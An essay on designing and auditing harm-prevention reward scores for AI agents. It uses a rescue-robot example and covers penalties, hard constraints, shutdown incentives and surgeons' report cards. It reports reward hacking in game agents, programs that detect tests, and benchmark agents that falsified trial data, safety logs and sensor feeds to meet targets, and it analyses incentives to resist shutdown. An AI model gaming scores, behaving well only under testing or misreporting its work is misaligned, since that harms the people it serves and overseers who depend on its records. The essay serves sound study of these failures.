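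The gain from counting harm can be large. The paper applied its method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

### Failing to help

If the default for a lifeguard is to stay in her chair, she does no harm by ignoring a drowning swimmer, because staying put is the default. Philosophers call this an omission. In their usual, milder example, someone who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs hasn't harmed him, although he would have been happier with them.

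*Counterfactual harm* lets the default depend on duty. A passer-by with no duty to treat a patient does no harm by doing nothing. If guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, giving it becomes the default, and a doctor who does nothing harms the 30% of patients who die untreated but would have lived with the treatment. A town can likewise set the default for its lifeguard to what a watchful lifeguard would do.

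Beckers and colleagues think comparing with no treatment is a serious mistake, because by that standard a clinic that treated nobody would harm nobody. They replace the default action with a default level of well-being. An act harms someone if he ends up below that level and choosing that act over some alternative caused him to end up there rather than better off. A customer who leaves no tip therefore harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country without tipping.

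The two approaches give different figures for the same treatments. In the last column, the default level is being cured.

| Choice | Patients who survive | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, by the method of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 46%, calculated the same way, are patients who die untreated but would have been saved by at least one treatment.

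The objection about treating nobody is strongest against an agent that only minimises harm. An agent that also values survival prefers treatment 2 to no treatment when λ is below 3, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is then greater than 0.5. *Counterfactual harm* replies that the other method measures every treatment against the best possible choice for each patient. People don't normally call a drug harmful because a different one would have suited a particular patient better. For a prevented-harm score, the most useful default is probably doing the job competently. That default counts harm from neglect against the agent, but not harm it could have avoided only with hindsight.

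The list of alternatives matters as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues discuss a woman who breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while pulling the swimmer out of a river. Whether she harmed the swimmer depends on whether she could have made the rescue without breaking the arm, and on whether the swimmer could expect to get out unhurt or merely alive. An agent that writes its own list of alternatives can avoid being charged with the harm by leaving out the gentler rescue.

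### Harm that would have happened anyway

A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels nearby were about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it. The same deaths would have occurred if the drone had done nothing, so the simple comparison assigns it zero harm. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome before another cause can.

Beckers and colleagues, who give this example, use Halpern's definition of causation, which lets an observer change the act while holding some other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees. If that stays fixed and the drone drops no bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. *Counterfactual harm* can give the same result by leaving out the effect the drone has through changing the rebels' behaviour.

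Somebody then has to decide which effects to ignore. Suppose Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops another thief from taking two. In a second story, Alice shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, but *Counterfactual harm* counts the theft, but not the shot, as the relevant harm, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. That may match most people's intuitions, but an agent that chose for itself which effects to ignore could excuse almost any harm it caused.

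Holding facts fixed can also attribute too much harm to the agent. In a counterexample from the same paper, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Halpern's definition allows an observer to hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, and under that assumption the soldier would have lived if the officer had tried to rescue him. The definition therefore counts the officer as harming the soldier, even though he couldn't have saved him.

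On Unruh's account, a person suffers harm if he is worse off than he was earlier or if his well-being is negative, whatever would otherwise have happened. Critics say the account fails to count death as a harm, which Unruh disputes. Either way, it identifies who has suffered harm but not who caused it, because a swimmer who is pushed off a pier and one who slips are both worse off than they were a minute before.

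The lifeguard may also knock someone in by accident and then fail to pull him out. *Letting Climate Change* calls this letting oneself do harm, and argues for treating it as an unusual case of allowing harm in which the agent's own role still matters. It is safer for a score to count the drowning as harm she caused, and to apply most of the penalty only if he drowns, rather than when he falls in, so that she still has a reason to rescue him.

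### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who gives caused harm more weight than benefits should do as little as possible. Their argument is about moral theories, but a score that penalizes caused harm more heavily has the same structure.

Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so the drive may change who is born. Those people and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, but nobody has reason to expect the drive to cause more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

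Suppose the drive eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000. If the agent loses 2 points for each death it causes and gains 1 for each it prevents, the drive scores −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000, and the value of the groceries can't offset that. Sitting still scores 0, because the agent only allows whatever happens.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the idea of restoring the balance by giving extra weight to benefits the agent actively produces. They give another case, in which you have one vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. If benefits you produced yourself counted for much more, you should save the one, which seems plainly wrong.

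MacAskill and Mogensen consider six other replies and find none convincing. One is that unforeseeable effects have no moral importance. Another is that you don't do harm if the harm passes through other people's free choices. A third is that an action can be justified if it looks good for everyone beforehand. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes a further doubt, that freezing in place also sets off chains of events and so isn't merely allowing them. MacAskill and Mogensen are sceptical, but concede that some other way of merely allowing the future might work better, though they suspect it would be about as unattractive.

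Their own solution is to spend one's life on actions that should greatly improve the far future. With the weights above, the drive becomes acceptable if it prevents more than 2,000 deaths for the 1,000 it causes. The solution is very demanding for a person and could be dangerous in an AI system, which would escape paralysis by taking large steps to shape the future.

A designer can answer this argument more easily, because a score doesn't have to be a complete moral theory. The town can count only harms that its simulator traces to the agent within a year, which excludes the remote effects of a drive. But each limit leaves a gap. A harm that arrives after 13 months isn't counted, and if the score excludes harm that passes through other people's choices, the lifeguard can pay a boy to do the pushing. The argument is most serious for a capable program that plans far ahead under a score with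 no such limits.

### A penalty or a ban

A penalty for causing harm sets how much harm an agent must prevent to justify each harm it causes. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* treats this as an advantage, because a suitable ratio forbids killing one person to save three but permits killing one to save billions. However, an AI system given such a ratio may kill someone because it wrongly believes that doing so will save billions.

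In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for hard constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. If an AI system plans to kill millions of innocent people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than a good reason. In Barrington's model, the agent first compares options by how badly they violate its duties, and uses their other value only to break ties.

D'Alessandro objected to absolute bans because nearly every act carries some risk of killing. Barrington's solution is to round the expected violation. Suppose the agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.001. If driving a rescue boat fast has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a swimmer, the expected deaths round to 0, so the agent may do it. The same chance of killing 1,000 swimmers gives 0.01 expected deaths, so the agent must choose something safer if it can. If every option rounds to more than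 0, the agent still prefers a thousand deaths to extinction.

Rounding creates a loophole for repeated small risks. If each push has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drowning someone, each push's risk rounds to 0, but 10,000 pushes would drown about one person on average. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent's past risks add up, which requires a reliable record of them.

A constrained agent can also act oddly under uncertainty. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who must not kill but has no duty to save lives, pointing a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and nobody else is in danger. If a 1% risk of killing rounds to 0, Ronnie should pull the trigger, although he shouldn't if he knew which chamber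 was loaded, whichever it was. Barrington defends this as reasonable for someone with such duties. But it also seems to give Ronnie a reason not to check which chamber is loaded, and avoiding such checks is a bad trait in a rescue robot.

To train such an agent, Barrington proposes two modules, one that suggests actions that maximise reward and another that vetoes those that are too risky. Alternatively, the designer can penalise the risk itself. A program would then lose points for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. Both methods depend on how well the designer words the ban. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

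A ban suits acts that an outsider can recognise as they happen, such as pushing someone off a pier, because enforcing it doesn't require predicting what would have happened otherwise. A penalty is better for risks that come with doing the job, such as driving the boat fast. A town can use both, but neither gives the robot a reason to leave the garage, so the town still has to reward it for keeping people safe.

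## Setting the size of the penalty

Suppose a town gives a rescue program c points for each rescue and deducts D points for each death, but charges nothing for putting people in danger. Let p now stand for the probability that a rescue succeeds. If the program pushes a swimmer in and then goes after him, it can expect

pc − (1 − p)D

points. This is more than zero whenever

D < cp/(1 − p).

With c at 1, the break-even penalty rises steeply with skill.

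| Chance that a rescue succeeds | Pushing pays if a death costs less than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99 points |
| 99.9% | 999 points |

This is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and it ignores discounting and any points deducted for the push itself. A penalty can stop working as the program gets better at rescues. If the town sets D at 50 when p is 0.9, each push loses 4.1 points on average, so the program doesn't push anyone. Once further training raises p to 0.99, each push gains 0.49 points on average. Estimates of p from real rescues will probably also be too low, because a program that stages a rescue can pick a strong swimmer on a calm day.

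A rescuer who never failed would still push people in, no matter how large D was. The town therefore has to penalize the push itself. If it notices every push, a penalty somewhat larger than the credit is enough, whatever the rescuer's skill.

### What a large penalty can guarantee

Robot designers often attach a large penalty to failure and hope it is large enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is justified. If rewards are bounded and each action has one certain result, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever that is still possible, and any larger penalty does the same.

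The penalty has to be larger if failure comes late. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a failure that comes 20 steps after it became unavoidable is discounted to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its full size, so the designer would need a penalty about eight times as large as for an immediate failure.

The theorem covers only what the designer defines as failure. If failure means a death, and the program's rescues always succeed, pushing people in never leads to failure, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. A finite penalty does prevent it if failure is defined as the program pushing somebody in. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a weaker version for policies that act partly at random, where a large enough penalty makes the policy approximately safe.

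These results describe optimal policies, and training may not produce one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained programs on Atari games and penalised certain "catastrophes", such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. In two of the three games, the penalty was larger than the program's best possible score, yet the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, the cause seemed to be forgetting. Even after a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. When Saunders and colleagues stopped training and made the program always take its top-rated action, it attempted no catastrophes.

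Those networks were small by today's standards, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But a program that hasn't learned about a penalty, or has forgotten it, can't respond to it. Massiani and colleagues also warn that a very large penalty can interfere with exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

### When stopping scores better than carrying on

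A heavy penalty can push a program's expected total score below zero. If stopping all activity counts as zero, the program then scores higher by stopping.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical model of general intelligence that no computer could run in full. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and they show that dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

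Two theorems follow. If every reward is negative and some action is certain to kill the agent immediately, the agent takes such an action. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids such actions as long as it has an alternative worth more than zero. Martin and colleagues describe the first case as having rewards between −1 and 0, but their proof works only if every reward is below zero, because an agent that could keep living with rewards of exactly 0 would gain nothing by dying.

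Suppose an agent can earn 0.4 points a step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Living is worth 4 points and death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to live. Now the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Living is then worth −6, but death ends the task and is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would not change which policy is best. The designer can fix the problem by including death in the model as a state whose reward shifts with the others. Death then earns −1 a step and is worth −10, so the agent prefers to live.

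An agent that has to learn about its environment may behave differently. It never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that it was safe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually estimates its chance of dying as zero on the path it actually follows.

This model represents death as missing probability, which arises when the agent's forecasts for its next observation add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing part corresponds to a chance of dying, and propose treating it as ignorance. An agent that assumed the worst about whatever it couldn't predict would then count the missing part as −1 forever, and would avoid it. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

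So the theorem depends on a choice about how to model endings. Programmers make the same choice, often without noticing, when their code gives a finished episode a value of zero.

Martin and colleagues suggest that a wish to die could serve as a tripwire, because an agent might destroy itself once it became capable enough to threaten people. They also concede that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk. A rescue robot that switched itself off on a dangerous afternoon would leave swimmers without help.

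### The Road Runner agent

Some game-playing agents of the 2010s died on purpose for another reason. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and gets points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Saunders and colleagues describe agents that learned to die at a precise moment in level 1. The game then made them repeat part of that level, where they earned more than they could on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

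The agent gained reward by losing a life and replaying part of the game, and it would have gained even if the game had no negative rewards. People often say instead that it died to avoid losing on level 2. A designer could remove the gain by giving no reward for the repeated stretch, or by making the penalty for a lost life larger than the reward available from the replay.

Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths by having a person block fatal moves, then training a second network to take over. After 16 million frames, the agent got around the blocking by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote, a position the blocking network apparently didn't recognise as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training examples and retrained the blocking network. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared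 with 0.005 without any blocking.

### Giving each ending its own value

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found the zero-value mistake in programs that learn by imitating experts. These programs learn a reward for each step but usually assign zero reward to the time after an episode ends. If the learned rewards are always negative, the program tends to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. If they are always positive, it lingers near the goal to keep collecting them.

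Their repair is to treat the time after the end as a state with its own reward. If that state is worth r_end per step, the ending adds

γr_end/(1 − γ)

to the final reward. At −1 a step and a discount factor of 0.9, that is −9. Kostrikov and colleagues had the program learn r_end by comparing the expert's behaviour with its own, so that an ending could count as good or bad depending on the task. They could have used the formula to calculate the value of an ending directly, but in practice this was much less stable than having the program work it out step by step.

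A single value for all endings may not be enough. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. A lifeguard program's shift might end because the beach has closed, the program has crashed or somebody has drowned. If all three have the same value, the program has an incentive to choose whichever is quickest or easiest to reach. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes assigning a deliberately low value to every ending. This suits a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls over, but would discourage a program from finishing a task successfully.

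Ending episodes as a punishment can also weaken the other penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a training method in which breaking a safety rule brings a probability δ of termination, and the program keeps only a share 1 − δ of its reward for that step. Penalties shrink by the same proportion. If the penalty for jerky movement is 0.5 points and δ is 0.8, breaking a safety rule reduces that penalty to 0.1. The paper replaces every penalty with a positive reward for the desired behaviour, so the program loses reward when an episode is terminated. This suits tasks the program should continue, but not tasks it should finish, because Kostrikov and colleagues found that programs with only positive rewards put off finishing.

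A recent experiment with an image generator shows how much the rewards and penalties for stopping can matter. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model draws a picture, checks it against the request and either edits it or declares it done. One version lost 0.5 points for declaring a wrong picture done. A second version had the same penalty, plus a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty for editing a correct picture. The second version had a reason to stop once it was 50% sure the picture was correct, instead of only when it was certain. Its accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of its 116 failures were wrong pictures that it had declared done. The comparison used one training run of each version and changed two rewards at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

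### Surgeons' report cards

The penalty's effect also depends on which deaths it covers. Suppose the town deducts D only when a swimmer dies during an attempted rescue. The lifeguard gains by going in only if pc exceeds (1 − p)D, which is the break-even condition again. With c at 1 and D at 99, she stays in her chair unless the swimmer has a better than 99% chance of surviving. The penalty that deters her from pushing people in therefore also deters her from helping the swimmers in most danger.

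Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania have faced a milder version of this. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added the rates of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The penalty for a death was damage to the surgeon's reputation, and it applied only if the surgeon had agreed to operate on the patient.

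Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared older patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by patients' hospital use in the year before treatment. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients did not. This suggests that hospitals and surgeons were selecting healthier patients for bypasses, since they can choose who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack.

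To see who gained and who lost, Dranove and colleagues then followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Bypass operations increased only among the healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Among sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because mortality in this group rose by 0.82 percentage points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect but did not rise significantly under another.

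Other studies found that the report cards saved lives. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Hannan and colleagues in which New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The rate fell among both the best and worst performers. A 1998 study by Peterson and colleagues also found lower mortality. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as these studies had, they too found that deaths within a year fell, by about one percentage point, which they attribute to the healthier mix of patients.

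The disagreement is mostly about whom to count. A death rate among surgery patients omits the deaths of people whom every surgeon turned away, just as a readmission rate omits patients who died at home. Dranove and colleagues have the better design on this point. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall in New York, because Hannan's figures adjusted for recorded illness and the measured change in patients was small. Surgery may have improved while some of the sickest patients lost access to it. Heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of older bypass patients, so the harm to other candidates is unknown. The data cover at most the first four years.

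Elsewhere, publishing results may have done little to reduce mortality. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study that found mortality in Cleveland fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

In surveys, many surgeons said they avoided risky patients. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Leivaditis and colleagues describe another in which 66% of New York surgeons said they would be less willing to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for the aortic operation.

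### Why risk adjustment did not prevent selection

Both states tried to be fair to surgeons who took difficult cases by adjusting for risk, which means comparing a surgeon's deaths with the number a statistical model predicts from the patients' age and recorded illnesses. A surgeon who loses 7 patients when the model predicts 8 has done better than one who loses 3 when it predicts 2. According to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Pennsylvania's reports rate each surgeon's mortality as lower than expected, as expected or higher than expected.

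With a perfect model, a surgeon would on average lose nothing by accepting a very sick patient. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons may still refuse. Doctors can see things the model leaves out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Weaker surgeons can look as good as better ones by operating on healthy patients, who usually do well with either. And surgeons who fear a bad rating may avoid sick patients because those patients' results vary more, even if the model is right on average.

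That fear is reasonable when a surgeon is rated on few operations. Pennsylvania rated surgeons with as few as 30. If each operation carries a 3% risk of death, the model predicts 0.9 deaths, but an average surgeon has a 23% chance of losing two or more patients, which is more than twice the predicted number.

A model can also underestimate the risk for the sickest patients in particular. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that doctors who treat these patients will then look worse than they are and become anxious to avoid them. If a patient's true risk is 20% and the model predicts 12%, the surgeon who accepts her can expect, on average, 0.08 more deaths on their record than the model predicts.

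Some states responded by leaving certain patients out of the published figures. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons became less averse to risk after regulators excluded heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Surgeons may still avoid other high-risk patients, and an exclusion gives hospitals a reason to put doubtful cases in the excluded category.

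A town can avoid most of this problem by penalising its lifeguard for every death on the beach, whether or not she went in. If a swimmer would certainly drown without her, she receives the penalty D for staying in her chair, so going in is better if she has any chance of success.

### Setting the numbers together

A designer can set the numbers in this order.

1. Choose the death penalty D and apply it to every death in the area the agent is responsible for.
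2. Charge d for each act of endangering someone. If observers notice the act with probability m, then md has to exceed everything a successful push can earn, including any side payments.
3. Set the credit c low enough that the agent never gains when somebody gets into trouble, whoever caused it.
4. List the ways the agent's duty can end, and give each ending a value that gives the agent no reason to bring it about.

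To test this on the lifeguard, suppose a program saves 99.9% of the swimmers it goes in for, and half of all struggling swimmers would drown without help. The town sets D at 100 and d at 5, and notices half of all pushes. The columns start with a credit of 1 and the penalty for a death, then add one change at a time.

| What the program does | Credit and death penalty only | Add the charge for pushing | Drop the credit to 0 | Give leaving a value |
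|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a swimmer in and tries to rescue him | 0.9 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Tries to rescue a swimmer who got into trouble unaided | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Warns him early, so that he stays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the beach before he gets into trouble | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

With only a penalty for deaths, the program still gains points by pushing people. Adding the charge stops the pushing, but the program still earns 0.9 points by keeping quiet about the tide and 0 by giving a warning. Dropping the credit for rescues removes the incentive to keep quiet, but each rescue then lowers the program's score slightly on average, so it does better by leaving the beach than by staying to help. The last change penalizes it for the 0.5 deaths that its absence would cause.

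The −50 penalty should apply only if the program leaves of its own accord. If the town also deducted 50 points when a supervisor switched the program off, the program would have a reason to resist. The town could instead give an ordered shutdown the score the program would have expected from staying, here −0.1, so that the program gains nothing by resisting or provoking the order. Someone other than the program must estimate both numbers.

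The advantage of warning people is now only 0.1 points, which a small drawback to giving warnings could outweigh. Deducting another point whenever any swimmer gets into trouble would raise the advantage to 1.1. Without a credit for rescues, the program may learn slowly, but the town can add potential-based rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. A human lifeguard would also need a wage, which the town can pay by the shift.

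## Testing the score before it is used

A designer can test a prevented-harm score on paper before using it to reward an agent. For each way of raising the score, the designer writes one deliberately harmful policy, works out what it would earn over a season, and compares that with what honest work would earn. If any harmful policy earns more, the town should reject the score.

The formula S = B − cnp shows most of the ways to game the score: creating a danger and then removing it, exaggerating the forecast, reducing the number of people at risk, and recording the harm in the wrong category. The test should also cover neglect, such as not warning anyone about the tide.

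### Three drafts of one score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town wants a rescue program to guard a beach that gets 100,000 visits a summer. Without the program, three people would drown there each summer. If the program works honestly, one person drowns and the program makes 12 rescues. The town first considers giving 1 point per rescue and 10 points for each death below a forecast of three, so honest work earns 12 + 20 = 32 points.

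| What the program does | Rescues and forecast | Comparison beaches | Whole coast | People who drown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 32 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Keeps quiet about the tide and makes 30 rescues | 48 | 18 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Pushes 40 people in and rescues 99% of them | 67.6 | 16 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Talks the forecast up to five | 52 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Files the drowning as a heart attack | 42 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
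| Sends the weakest swimmers, a tenth of all visits, to an unguarded cove | 31 | 23 | 14 | 1.6 |

Four harmful policies score higher than honest work under the town's first score. The town therefore drops the credit for rescues, gets the number of drownings from the coroner, and replaces its forecast with that summer's drowning rate at similar unguarded beaches, which is 3 per 100,000 visits. With these changes, none of the four policies scores higher than honest work.

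But sending weak swimmers away now earns more than honest work. The baseline for the remaining 90,000 visits is 2.7 deaths, and 0.4 people drown on the beach, so the program earns 23 points. Under the first score, this policy earned one point less than honest work. A town that rechecked only the four policies that had failed would have missed it, so the designer has to retest every policy on the list after each change. The last score counts visits and drownings along the whole coast, including the 1.2 people who drown in the cove.

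Ties and near ties with honest work also need checking. Under the last score, the program gains nothing by lobbying over the forecast or falsifying its log, which is fine as long as it can't influence the coroner or the comparison beaches. Pushing people in is more worrying because it scores only 4 points less than honest work over 40 pushes, or 0.1 points a push, and the whole gap comes from the 1% of rescues that fail.

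The designer should therefore recalculate each total assuming that the program never fails and is never caught. Pushing then scores 20, the same as honest work, so the town needs a separate penalty. If the town deducts a point whenever a swimmer gets into trouble, honest work scores 8 and pushing scores −32. But the program could then raise its score by leaving incidents out of its log, so the designer should add hiding incidents to the list, and someone other than the program has to count them.

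### Letting a program search

Nobody can list every way to raise a score on a real beach, so the next test is to let a learning program search for high scores in a simulator. The testers then judge the results by a second measure that the program cannot access.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small worlds built on this plan. Each has a visible reward, which the program tries to maximise, and a hidden performance function, which describes what the designers want. In one, as in the box world from the tests of impact penalties, the program's quickest route to its goal leaves a box stuck. The hidden function deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner.

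Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent learning methods. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, because the programs' training gave them no information about the box. An auditor can compare a score with a hidden measure in the same way to find out what the score leaves out.

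The hidden measure covers the task as well as safety. A program that stands still does no damage in these worlds, but it can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A town could count the people who swam and went home without getting into trouble. A program that emptied the beach or pushed people into the water would then score badly. Leike and colleagues tailored each hidden measure to one world and regard general measures as mostly an open problem, so the town will have to write its own measure.

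The town also has to avoid using the hidden measure to choose between programs. If it trains 50 programs and keeps the one that does best on the hidden measure, it is optimising that measure too, and part of the best result will be luck. It is safer to use the measure only to reject scores, and to hold back another measure for the final check.

### What a search can miss or invent

A search finds only what the simulator allows. If the simulated lifeguard can't touch anyone on the pier, the program will never discover pushing.

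A program can also find tricks that work only in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to survive monsters' fireballs in the video game Doom. The program practised inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. It found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever shooting, and it could put out fireballs that were starting to form. Neither trick works in the real game. A rescue program trained in a learned simulator might likewise find a flight path after which simulated swimmers stop drowning. The auditor should replay any impressive policy in a different simulator before trusting it.

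Someone should watch the replays too. In an early StarCraft II experiment, rewards rose and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they looked, they found that the agents had left the area where the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI had then taken over and fought the battles.

A score that passes the test once may still have loopholes that a better search would find. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Their agent succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time, but without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make each monster look like a different one at every step, and waited until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this loophole, and Klissarov and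 colleagues suspect that theirs did because it explored more deeply. A town that upgrades its rescue program should therefore repeat the audit.

One of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected comes close to a case of harm prevention with real equipment. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable, and it did so for two seconds. But it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. This made damage to the reactor more likely, and the program's score had no term for that risk. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to do it again in case the machine broke. The team then retrained the program successfully without those coils.

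These are researchers' accounts of surprising cases, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. The case most like the lifeguard example is still the StarCraft team that let enemies' shields recover so it could damage them again.

### Programs that recognise the test

A program may also behave well only while somebody is testing it. In one of Leike and colleagues' worlds, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the program can see when. The program loses points for crossing a certain tile only when the supervisor is there, but it is meant to behave the same way in both cases. They compare behaving differently under supervision to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

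Even a simple program can behave differently when it is being tested. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Wilke and others with small self-copying programs. The researchers tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying until it was over.

The town can run the same simulated season twice, once with cameras on the pier and once without, and compare how many swimmers get into trouble. If the numbers differ, the results from the run with cameras are weak evidence of what happens on an ordinary afternoon without them.

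### AI agents with a target to meet

The programs described so far learned by trial and error on a single score. Many current agents are language models that get a role, a task and a target in writing. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tests how such agents behave when they can't meet the target honestly. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, first appeared in December 2025 and has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in health care and medical research. In each scenario, the agent works with files and scripts on a simulated computer.

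Each scenario has two wordings, one that orders the agent to ensure the result (mandated) and one that only states how much depends on it (incentivised). In the revised version, four AI judges rated each run from 0 to 5 for misconduct, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. Any two judges agreed on whether a run scored 3 or more in at least 86% of cases. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across the 12 models tested.

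In a clinical-trial scenario, an agent met its target by rewriting the results of ineligible patients. Eligibility rules often exclude people a treatment could hurt, so the same edit in a real trial might have injured someone.

Several scenarios count safety incidents, so they closely resemble a prevented-harm score. In one, a hospital needs a safety index of 98 to avoid an outside audit, and a script lowers the index if it finds more than three incidents that need review. In an earlier round of tests, Li and colleagues found that a small Qwen model invented incident data and filtered the reports to reach a target of this kind. A larger Qwen model did not change the incidents and accepted the lower index. In the revised results, 9 of 24 runs broke the rules in a scenario about monitoring patient safety, and 3 of 22 did in one about reporting surgical accidents. In the formula, hiding incidents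 reduces c, the share of harm that is recorded.

Agents in a trucking scenario had to deliver vaccines on time, which was impossible if the drivers took their required rests. Some agents wrote fake rest periods into the logs, and one also stopped the fatigue sensors from sending data. This put drivers in more danger, but the agents were rewarded for punctual deliveries and gained nothing from the danger itself.

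None of the violations that Li and colleagues describe involves an agent creating a danger to get credit for removing it. The scenarios gave agents records to change but little opportunity to create a danger. The benchmark is good evidence that agents will alter records to meet a target, but weak evidence of how often they do so in real work, because Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some of the scenarios.

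A more direct test would be fairly easy to build. An agent could look after a simulated computer network, earn a point for each outage it repaired, and have permission to restart any machine. The experimenter would count the outages caused by the agent's commands.

### How wording and pressure change the result

An audit should use the instructions the agent will get in deployment, because small changes in wording or role can greatly change its behavior. Two ODCV-Bench scenarios ask for almost the same statistical check. Agents broke the rules in 16 of 24 runs when helping a researcher publish in a journal, but in 1 of 22 when reviewing grant applications for a government agency.

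Stressing a target can be a harder test than ordering the model to meet it. One Qwen model reported a hospital's patient satisfaction honestly when the prompt demanded a passing result, but raised the lowest patients' scores from the low 80s to the low 90s when the prompt only stressed the target. Newer models aren't reliably safer. Between versions, the violation rate rose by about 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT, while the changes in seven other model families were small enough to be chance.

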